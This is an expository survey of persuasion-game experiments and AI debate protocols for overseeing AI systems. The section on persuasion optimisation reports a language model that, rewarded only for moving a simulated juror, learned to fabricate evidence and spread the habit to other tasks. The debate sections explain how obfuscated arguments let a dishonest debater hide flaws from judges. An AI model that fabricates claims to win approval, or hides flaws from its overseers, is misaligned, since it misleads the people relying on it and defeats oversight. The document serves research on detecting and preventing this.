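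But too many of the others also found an acceptable lie. Only codex A would have helped the listener. With codex C, he would have made fewer errors by refusing everybody. Even among people who only had to tell the truth, 12 to 20 per cent failed. The theory assumes that speakers follow their procedure exactly, but in the experiment they only tended to follow it.

### The least that could lie behind a boast

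A listener can also reason backwards from a claim to the truths that could have led to it. The historian Baruch Halpern reads the annals of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser this way, asking what is the least the king could have done before making each boast. A claim to have conquered Egypt, for example, might mean that he raided a border post in Sinai.

*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to generalise the codex model. The generalised model starts with a list of the states that the speaker might claim in each true state, whether or not any codex would produce that list. The list may be limited because the speaker cannot invent bolder claims, or because he fears that his audience knows too much to believe them. For example, if a listener knows that the speaker exaggerates by at most one fact, he can infer from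 a claim of four favourable facts out of five that there are at least three.

Conradie and colleagues also drop the assumptions that the two sides meet only once and that the listener knows what the speaker wants. Over several meetings, the listener revises his view of how the speaker distorts the truth. The speaker can exploit this by letting the listener think he has worked out the distortion while distorting the truth in a different way. How well the listener can work back from the message to the truth therefore depends on how well he understands the way the speaker lies.

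### People who trust silence

The unravelling argument depends on listeners treating silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which a speaker could disclose or withhold private information. Speakers disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Those who expected listeners to judge silence generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many listeners were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

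Suppose a seller's goods have quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, and buyers pay 2.2 when he doesn't disclose the quality. Sellers with quality 1 or 2 then do best to stay silent. Their goods are worth 1.5 on average, so buyers overpay by an average of 0.7. The sellers are responding correctly to the buyers' behavior, and unravelling stops because buyers overestimate the quality of silent sellers' goods. A buyer who never learns the quality of what he bought cannot notice this mistake.

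Listeners also have trouble when the speaker must show evidence. Burdea and colleagues gave each speaker two cards with values from 1 to 9. The listener should accept if the cards add up to at least 11. The speaker made a claim about both cards, and the listener then saw one of them. The speaker chose that card in one version of the game, and the listener chose it in the other. In both versions, the best rule is to accept when the higher card is at least 7, which is right for 66 of the 81 possible hands.

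The 96 speakers understood their task. When they could choose which card to show, they picked the higher one 96 per cent of the time. In both versions they lied about roughly 80 per cent of unjustified hands, and only three never lied.

| Share of correct decisions | Speaker chooses the card | Listener chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| What listeners achieved | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| What the best rule would have achieved against the same speakers | 82.2% | 84.4% |

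A listener who ignored the speaker, always looked at the same card and accepted a 6 or more would be right 75.3 per cent of the time on average, so the listeners gained little from the conversation. When listeners chose the card themselves and it matched the speaker's claim, they usually accepted, even if its value was low and the claim could still be false about the other card. The theoretical rule earned more than 98 per cent of what the best reply to these speakers' behaviour would have earned, although their lies did not follow the pattern that makes the rule credible.

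### Speakers who do not use their commitment

In an experiment with 384 students at New York University, Fréchette and colleagues tested whether people understand commitment. An urn contained one red ball and two blue ones, and one was drawn at random. The listener earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the speaker earned $2 whenever the listener guessed red. The speaker chose how often to send the message "red", "blue" or nothing after each colour, and the listener saw this plan. The speaker then learned the colour and could secretly choose again. The message came from the original plan with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, which measured how far the speaker could commit. Some speakers could send any message, while others could only tell the truth or send nothing.

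A fully committed speaker who can lie is in the prosecutor's position. His best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which wins two-thirds of the time if the listener guesses red when indifferent. A fully committed speaker who cannot lie can do equally well by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and admitting that the rest are blue. More commitment should therefore lead speakers who can lie to reveal more, and speakers who cannot lie to reveal less.

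The table shows the correlation between the ball and the guess, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the listener is always right. It also shows the correlation a listener would have achieved by drawing the right conclusions from the speakers' plans and messages. These early results, which Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017, cover the last 15 of 25 rounds.

| Can the speaker lie? | Commitment | Theory | With a perfect listener | Actual |
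|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| No | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| No | 100% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Yes | 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Yes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Commitment changed behavior in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. In theory, it should make no difference whether a fully committed speaker can lie, yet listeners learned far more from speakers who could not lie.

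Part of the reason is that hiding good news feels wrong. Fully committed speakers who could not lie should never have revealed a red ball, but they did so about half the time. About half of their plans hid most red balls, as the theory recommends. A third revealed nearly every red ball and hid most of the blue ones, as a speaker with no commitment would. Against a listener who understands it, this plan wins only about a third of the time. Fréchette and colleagues call this *commitment blindness*. Their simulations of a model with such speakers reproduced a considerable part of the gap between the two kinds of speaker.

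Listeners made mistakes too. When speakers could lie and had only 20 per cent commitment, a "red" message was almost no evidence that the ball was red, but listeners guessed red after it 37 per cent of the time. They also reacted to the word itself. When a "red" and a "blue" message implied the same chance of a red ball, listeners were 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red after "blue".

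Another version changed the listener's payoffs so that he should guess red only if its probability was at least 3/4. This should have made fully committed speakers who could lie reveal much more, raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.79. Given how speakers actually behaved, it would have risen only from 0.34 to 0.45 with a perfect listener, and with the real listeners it stayed at about 0.2.

### Language models as speakers and listeners

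Researchers have also given these roles to language models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from human debates, such as those on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The listener, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions on each claim, and the speaker's score was how far the listener moved towards the speaker's position. More capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, scored higher. Cheng and You then trained a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, as a speaker using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. It reached scores comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to other listeners.

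To check whether the simulated listener was plausible, Cheng and You asked 45 people to read transcripts of 149 conversations and judge its decisions. The readers generally found that it changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But they were judging the listener's reactions, so their answers do not show how far the same messages would have persuaded them.

The link to Bayesian persuasion is also loose. In the training, the speaker wrote its message after learning the state and had not committed to a rule for choosing messages. A Bayesian listener's belief does not change on average, so a speaker can gain very little on average if each step towards the speaker's position earns the same score and the listener's position closely follows the listener's belief. Consistent gains may therefore mean that the listener is too easily moved, not that the speaker has designed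 its evidence well.

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace commitment with a statement the speaker makes about his own honesty during the conversation. A car seller, for example, might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance that he is lying, and then say that the car is good. If half of such cars are good, and he always tells the truth about those, the probability that this one is good rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

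Nothing holds the seller to his 80 per cent. A seller who lies about every bad car can say exactly the same thing, so the statement is cheap talk and a sceptical buyer should stay at 50 per cent. Language models were not sceptical in tests by He and colleagues, who used five models as listeners in 100 test cases and counted how often they accepted, whether or not they should have. In one set of tests, the speaker knew the probabilities and payoffs in each case. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98 per cent of the time when it described its honesty and spelled out the calculation, compared with 58 per cent for a simple pitch and 56 per cent for emotional appeals and other rhetoric.

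Listeners were warier of DeepSeek's simple pitch when their instructions explained Bayesian persuasion. They accepted it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for listeners without the explanation. But they accepted the calculated pitch, which used the theory's vocabulary, 99 per cent of the time.

He et al. argue that the gains come from real Bayesian reasoning, not from looking like a calculation. Even if so, correct arithmetic doesn't protect a listener who takes the numbers from the speaker. A rational listener who must be at least 50 per cent sure to accept can do so 98 per cent of the time only if they start out at least 49 per cent sure. He et al. also tested the method on people and report that it consistently beat ordinary pitches. They found that small models tend to accept almost anything, which makes them poor substitutes for a careful human listener.

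### What happens when persuasion is the only goal

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One language model played the prosecutor, and another played a juror who gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. Training rewarded the prosecutor only for the change in that probability, apart from a small reward for correct formatting.

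Qwen3-4B, a small language model playing a prosecutor, tried to persuade a stubborn juror who started at a 10 per cent probability of guilt. It raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Its fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model used false information in nearly all trials against this juror, and in 73 per cent of trials against a neutral juror who started at 50 per cent. It also fabricated claims in conversations about selling a house and giving nutrition advice, for which it had not been trained.

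A speaker limited to hard evidence cannot invent claims, because he can make a statement only in states where it is available. In the Old Bailey games, the prosecutor was supposed to choose from the list, but nothing stopped it from adding to the list, and the juror rewarded it for doing so. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations and found that misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change his belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability. So were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, but the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest.

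Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor model whether its own fabricated claims were true. It sometimes said they were, and later versions accepted more of them, even though the claims had become easier to recognise as false. The model did even worse when asked in the middle of the argument. Training it to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining advice on acceptable tactics, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

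The juror was even less like a rational listener than the others. Across 100 test trials, the juror's confidence rose by an average of 86 points, from 10 to 96 per cent. A Bayesian juror who started at 10 per cent would expect to become that confident in at most about one trial in ten. The initial 10 per cent might have been too low for these cases, but that would not make the invented evidence worth believing. The experiment shows clearly what training against a credulous listener does to a speaker, but it provides much less evidence about how many people such a speaker would convince.

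### Which assumptions fail

People who play the speaker usually reply well to the listeners they face when they only have to choose what to show or hide, but they find planning ahead harder. Fréchette and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of how closely people's choices followed their payoffs under full commitment, where 0 means not at all. Speakers scored 0.99 when they could lie but only 0.17 when they could not, because their best plan was then to hide good news. Listeners scored 1.28 when speakers could lie and 1.73 when they could not. Most speakers change their behaviour when they can commit, but many do not see how to profit from committing.

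Sceptical inference fails more widely, among both people and models. A speaker who can only withhold evidence and doesn't understand commitment reveals more than is best for him, which helps the listener. If he can lie, the listener learns less than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new reason to make it hard for speakers to misreport what they know.

A listener who is not sceptical enough can also compensate by following a rule. In the card game, a person who accepts only when the higher card is at least 7 need not judge how suspicious to be, because the threshold already accounts for the speaker's selection.

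Models need a different remedy, since researchers often use them in place of people to train or test a speaker. Researchers can check a simulated listener without human participants. If its starting belief matches how often the claims are true, its average belief over many cases should end where it began. If the average keeps moving towards the speaker's position, the listener will reward persuasion that a rational listener would discount.

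## AI debate as a rule for accepting arguments

The prosecutor model in the Old Bailey games learned to invent evidence because the juror rewarded it for doing so. One remedy is to train a second model to expose the invented evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, who picks the winner.

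### The rules of the game

Two AI systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training repeats it over many questions so that each system learns to play in ways that win. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

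Suppose a judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only a few of the possible arguments, but if both systems chose theirs as well as they could, the winning answer is the one that would hold up against the arguments the judge didn't hear.

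Debate can also settle questions that the judge could not answer alone. Suppose Alice says that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many of them are below 512 and how many are above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob names the half with the wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. A million numbers would take 20 rounds.

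Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees a solution from only one side can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake. For real systems and judges, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

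### Debate as a persuasion rule

Irving and colleagues described debate in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Debate can also be described in terms of persuasion rules.

| Persuasion rules | AI debate |
|---|---|
| State | The facts that settle the question, which the debaters can see or work out and the judge cannot |
| Justified request | A claim to have the right answer, when the answer is right |
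| Statement | An argument, or a piece of evidence that a debater reveals |
| Persuasion rule | The rules of the game and the judge's instructions, which turn a debate into a win or a loss |
| Commitment | Fixing those rules and instructions before training |
| The speaker's best statement | Whatever training finds to win most often |
| Error probability | The chance that a wrong answer wins |

Unlike the speaker in a persuasion problem, whose request is fixed, debaters choose which answer to defend. If training works, both debaters should learn to defend the right one.

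Fixing the reward rule before training acts as a commitment because the debaters then adjust to it over many games. In an early test, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. The researchers trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which a real judge would not have.

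The pixels were hard evidence, since a debater could choose which ones to reveal but could not change them. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so they could prove that a stroke was there but not that one was missing. The honest debater therefore could not show the gap in a 5, which probably explains why it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8.

When the debaters use words, most statements are cheap talk, and the judge learns from them only because the opponent can challenge them. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice can state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can believe her. Glazer and Rubinstein use the same idea in a model where the listener asks one debater to name three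 favourable facts and lets the other refute one.

A judge who follows the rules must sometimes rule against his own opinion. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Hawaii may be the best answer, but under the rules Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Otherwise debaters could open with weak answers and improve them later. A judge training AI systems has less reason to break this rule than one choosing his own holiday, because his verdict only sets a reward and doesn't decide where anyone goes.

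The judge's commitment is still weaker than in the theory, because people do not follow instructions exactly. If Bob makes two points and Alice shows that one of them is misleading, she should win, but a judge who found the other point moving may still side with Bob. Training may also fail to produce debaters that argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

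### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how many bits, or yes-or-no entries, of a debate transcript the judge has to read. Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge reads only the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. If the computation has a million steps, the number takes 20 bits and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

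No method can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^k different bits of the input. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, he must be able to reach all of them, so he must read about 20. Choosing at random what to read can reduce this by at most about three bits. Random checking helped Glazer and Rubinstein's listener because nobody told him where to look, whereas here Bob tells the judge.

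The count understates the work of a human judge, who must understand the step that Bob names. Longer computations also take more bits, and one with a trillion steps takes 43. But the most important assumption is that Bob can always find the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave both debaters unlimited computing power and left the case of limited power as an open problem.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

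*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, the wrong step in an argument was often too hard to find. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could say where. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find with feasible effort.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests prove it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors. If he guesses, Alice can split the range again, and he has to guess again.

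Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof that the number is not prime, saying that one of the steps must be wrong but that she does not know which. A step the judge checks is always right if the argument is honest and almost always right if it is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they found no feature that distinguished them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that they only partly wrote out already had about 30 claims each, and the debaters' probabilities for a single claim never differed by more than about 100 per cent versus 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

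A long honest argument and an obfuscated one almost form an L. In a true L, the listener's error probabilities add up to at least 1 whatever rule he uses. Suppose both arguments have 1,000 steps, and the obfuscated one has a single false step that nobody can locate. A judge who checks ten steps has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so his chances of refusing the honest argument and of accepting the obfuscated one add up to at least 0.99.

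Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. That requires an argument short enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or one whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names a wrong step, and a person judges it. Their example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would judge a few sentences instead of reading a long draft, and the number of sentences would not grow with the length of the contract.

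They proved that an honest debater can win this way with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result also covers people whose judgements vary from one occasion to the next. The honest side then wins more often than not, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes a mistake unlikely.

The drawback is that Alice may not be able to write everything out. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce. If a claim rests on 99 others, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom level. A person has to judge only one of them, but Alice has to write them all and Bob has to go through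 them.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob admit that he does not know where the flaw is. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. Alice gains more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth.

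Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90 per cent and adds that exactly one is wrong. Alice will probably pick a true one and correctly say that his probability is too low. She gains little, because it is too low by only ten percentage points. If she also hides a flaw among ten parts of that sub-claim, she will gain even less next time.

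A dishonest Bob could give the same reply to an honest argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob again says that each is 90 per cent likely and that one must be wrong. He has denied a true conclusion, although each of his probabilities is off by only ten points. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, in which small errors about the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion. If the probability of an error in each sub-claim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

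If Alice has an argument with a small ρ and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she can profit from the debate whatever Bob does. If she often answers incorrectly, some version of Bob can keep her average winnings low, whether or not her arguments are stable. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument may lose, so the judge will reject some correct answers. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in its definition of stability.

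The guarantee against wrong answers has limits. Bob needs computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a step. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still be wrong on a small share of them.

Bob's best reply also depends on Alice's strategy, just as the winning move in rock, paper, scissors depends on the opponent's move. When one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply, game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good Bob exists for each Alice, but their procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

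### Requiring a margin of error

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses stability in a simpler way. In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's modelling assumptions is justified. The judge accepts the claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them, or two-thirds, support her. If most of the papers don't support her, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is false is at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4. For any number of papers, if Alice cites two-thirds of them and at most half support her, at least 1/6 of all the papers are false examples, so Bob's chance of picking one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Bob doesn't need to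 know in advance which papers are false, and the probability that 11 independent checks all miss a false example is only about 4 per cent.

If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 examples, a single false one is enough to overturn her majority. One random check would find it with a probability of only 1/50, and Bob could be sure of finding it only by checking all 50. The rules therefore let him object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if the claim is true.

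| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | False examples if there is no majority, at least | Chance that one random check finds one, at least | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

The judge sets the highest acceptable ρ in advance. Alice needs at least 66 papers if the limit is 4 and at least 55 if it is 10.

To handle arguments other than majority votes, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

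After Bob picks a paper, Alice must defend what she said about it by breaking that claim into sub-claims, and Bob objects or picks again. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of moving from one false claim to another, so he catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64. About 190 debates would catch a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, whereas splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims over three levels produces about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

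Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to find out what a person would judge is to ask. Suppose Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole argument, and he and the judge can ask m questions between them. If ρ is at least 4 at every step and no two questions at the bottom are the same, then for every true answer there is a false one whose chance of being accepted differs by at most m/ρ^d. With 32 questions and three rounds, the probabilities of rejecting the true answer and accepting the false one add up to at least 1/2. This is a weaker form of the L-principle, in which the minimum total error falls as the listener checks more.

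The guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate because honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Bob follows the same random procedure against any strategy Alice uses, so training does not have to find a new reply each time she changes it. The guarantee also holds for each question separately.

| Protocol | How Bob challenges Alice | What an honest Alice needs | When Bob can defeat a wrong answer |
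|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Names a false sub-claim | A right answer and enough computing power to defend it | When he has enough computing power to find the flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Names a false step in a complete argument | A complete argument in steps that people can judge | On every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Gives probabilities | A stable argument | On average, if he has adapted to Alice |
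| Li and colleagues' protocol | Objects to a sensitive claim or checks at random | A stable argument | On every question, after enough repeats |

### Asking for more than a bare majority

Li and colleagues do not discuss persuasion games, but their protocol resembles the random check in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model. In both, the speaker must describe the whole case before learning which part somebody will check. Suppose a speaker needs two favourable facts out of three. The speaker names two, and the listener checks one at random. A speaker with only one favourable fact passes half the time. This claim has a ρ of 2 by Li and colleagues' measure, which gives the same chance of 1/2.

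Glazer and Rubinstein's listener accepts this claim even though one false fact would overturn it, because he can make only one check and wants to make as few errors as possible. A judge who can repeat the debate can make it very unlikely that he accepts a wrong answer, but he also rejects true claims whose margin is too small.

Asking for a margin can also help a listener who has only one check. Suppose every number of supporting papers from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The listener asks for a list of t papers, where t is at least 50, checks one at random and accepts if it supports the claim. A speaker with k supporting papers, where k is less than t, fills the list with false examples and passes with probability k/t. Adding up the wrong acceptances when k is below 50 and the wrong refusals when it is between 50 and t gives

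2450/t + t/2 − 49.5

expected errors among the 100 cases. This is 24.5 if he asks for a bare majority of 50. It is smallest at t = 70, where it is 20.5. By asking for 66, the number that Li and colleagues' limit of 4 requires, he would make 20.6 errors.

### What the persuasion model takes for granted

In the 2004 model, a check always reveals the truth about one aspect, but in a debate, Bob's random choice leads to another claim by an AI system, and a person has to decide whether it is true. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Some sub-claims lead to hard evidence, such as a pixel or a dated record, but the claim that a paper's method is sound does not.

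The speaker in a persuasion problem also knows the state and can find his best statement without effort. An AI system, by contrast, may know the right answer but have only a fragile argument for it, or be unable to settle some of the sub-claims. A mathematical proof is maximally sensitive if every step matters, so a strict limit on ρ would exclude most proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts, leaving debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

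The protocols also treat human judgement as the standard of truth. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that can change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. An honest system trained by such a judge would learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

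### When the judge makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single language model, without an opponent, and sometimes gets a check wrong. Suppose a false claim passes a correct check with a probability of at most q, and the person carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c. In the worst case, every mistaken check lets the false claim through, so it passes with a probability of at most

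1 − c(1 − q).

The person sets a limit beforehand on the chance of accepting a false claim. They accept a claim only after it passes enough checks to guarantee that the chance is within that limit, and they end the review if any check fails.

In the example with 66 papers, q is about 3/4. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most 0.775, and he needs 12 checks to reduce its chance of passing them all to 5 per cent, compared with 11 if he never made mistakes. But a true claim is then guaranteed only a 0.9^12, or 28 per cent, chance of passing all 12. If he were right 99 per cent of the time, he would need 11 checks, and a true claim would pass them all at least 89 per cent of the time. Occasional mistakes by the judge therefore hurt honest debaters much more than they help dishonest ones.

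Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. A true claim would then pass all 11 checks at least 73 per cent of the time. The vote would help much less if the judges shared a belief bias, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

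Debate also relies on small claims being easier to judge than large ones. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with the same total effort. He can multiply them himself, or he can run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. He should accept a wrong product at most 5 per cent of the time and refuse a right one at most 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying is an exact method, but he makes a mistake up to 6.2 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent limit. With the five tests, he accepts a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a right one at least 91 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how demanding each task was. If multiplying were half as demanding as they assumed, it would meet both targets too.

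## Models of AI advisers whose aims are unknown

Training may give an AI system aims that nobody intended, and a company may build an adviser to serve the company's interests. AI debate assumes instead that training leaves each system wanting only to win. Several recent models keep the speaker and listener of persuasion theory, but the speaker is an AI system and the listener doesn't know what it wants.

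### Paying a system to reveal everything

Developers could try to remove the problem by choosing the system's aims, since they decide what reward it gets. Under Bayesian persuasion, a speaker whose payoff is a convex function of the listener's belief does best by revealing everything. Suppose a user thinks the answer to a question is yes with probability 0.3, and the system's reward is (2μ − 1)², where μ is the probability she gives to yes at the end. The reward is 0.16 if the system tells her nothing and 1 if it proves the answer, whether that is yes or no. The developer can give this reward without knowing the answer.

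The reward increases with the user's certainty, even when she is wrong. Real judges do not reliably update as Bayesian persuasion assumes, and the simulated juror in the Old Bailey games believed invented evidence. A system that left a user 96 per cent sure of something false would still receive a reward of about 0.85, so training would favour whatever made her sure.

The developer would also have to list the possible states in advance. That may be feasible for a narrow question, such as how far a share price will move next week, but not for most advice. A developer can penalise a system that refuses to answer, but it is much harder to make the answer truthful. Bayesian persuasion assumes that it is truthful.

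### Several advisers with different aims

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, leave the advisers' aims as they are and let the advisers compete. Each company commits to a way of conversing by releasing a fixed model. The user learns how the models behave and then makes the best use of them.

Suppose a doctor must choose between drugs A and B, and each manufacturer offers her an AI adviser. She wants only to prescribe the right drug, which she values at 1. Each adviser also values the right prescription at 1, but it values a prescription for its own company's drug at 3, so neither is well aligned with her. Because she always prescribes one of the two drugs, the advisers' biases cancel out, and the average of their payoffs is her own payoff plus 1.5, whichever she prescribes.

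Drug A is right for 60 per cent of patients and drug B for the rest. Each adviser gets 1 when the doctor prescribes the right drug and another 3 when she prescribes the adviser's own drug. If neither adviser reveals anything, she prescribes A to everybody, and B's adviser gets only 0.6 on average. It would get 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 by revealing the right drug for each patient, so silence is not an equilibrium. The same is true of any other outcome in which she makes mistakes. If she is right with probability V, the advisers' payoffs add up to 2V + 3. Telling her the right drug every time would raise the sum to 5, so at least one adviser would gain by doing it.

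The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the user does not need to know the weights. Under this condition, her payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get from an ideal adviser who fully shared her aims. The proof repeats the argument about the doctor. Any adviser could switch to conversing as the ideal adviser would, but in equilibrium none gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. That average, plus the constant, differs from the user's payoff by at most ε before the switch and at most ε after it, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

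The argument requires the user to act the same way whichever adviser makes the switch. She does so if one adviser can teach her the best action. Otherwise, she can test all the advisers beforehand and use only the one that serves her best, and the guarantee then holds without this requirement.

The advisers must also take account of each other. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each plan as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer designs evidence that gets every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge hears both and is right two-thirds of the time, no more often than if she convicted everybody. A prosecutor who foresaw the other side's evidence would gain by revealing the truth.

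Collina and colleagues tested how plausible the condition is. In one test, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and its scores stood for the user's payoffs. The researchers made 100 advisers by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted average of the advisers matched the user's payoffs with a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser's. For film ratings, where people's average ratings stood for the user's payoffs, the error was about 71 per cent lower. In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user never did worse than the theory guarantees.

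The condition may be easier to meet in these tests than in a real market. The tests measure average error, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest error over all actions and states. The advisers differed only in the wording of their instructions, and none had anything to sell.

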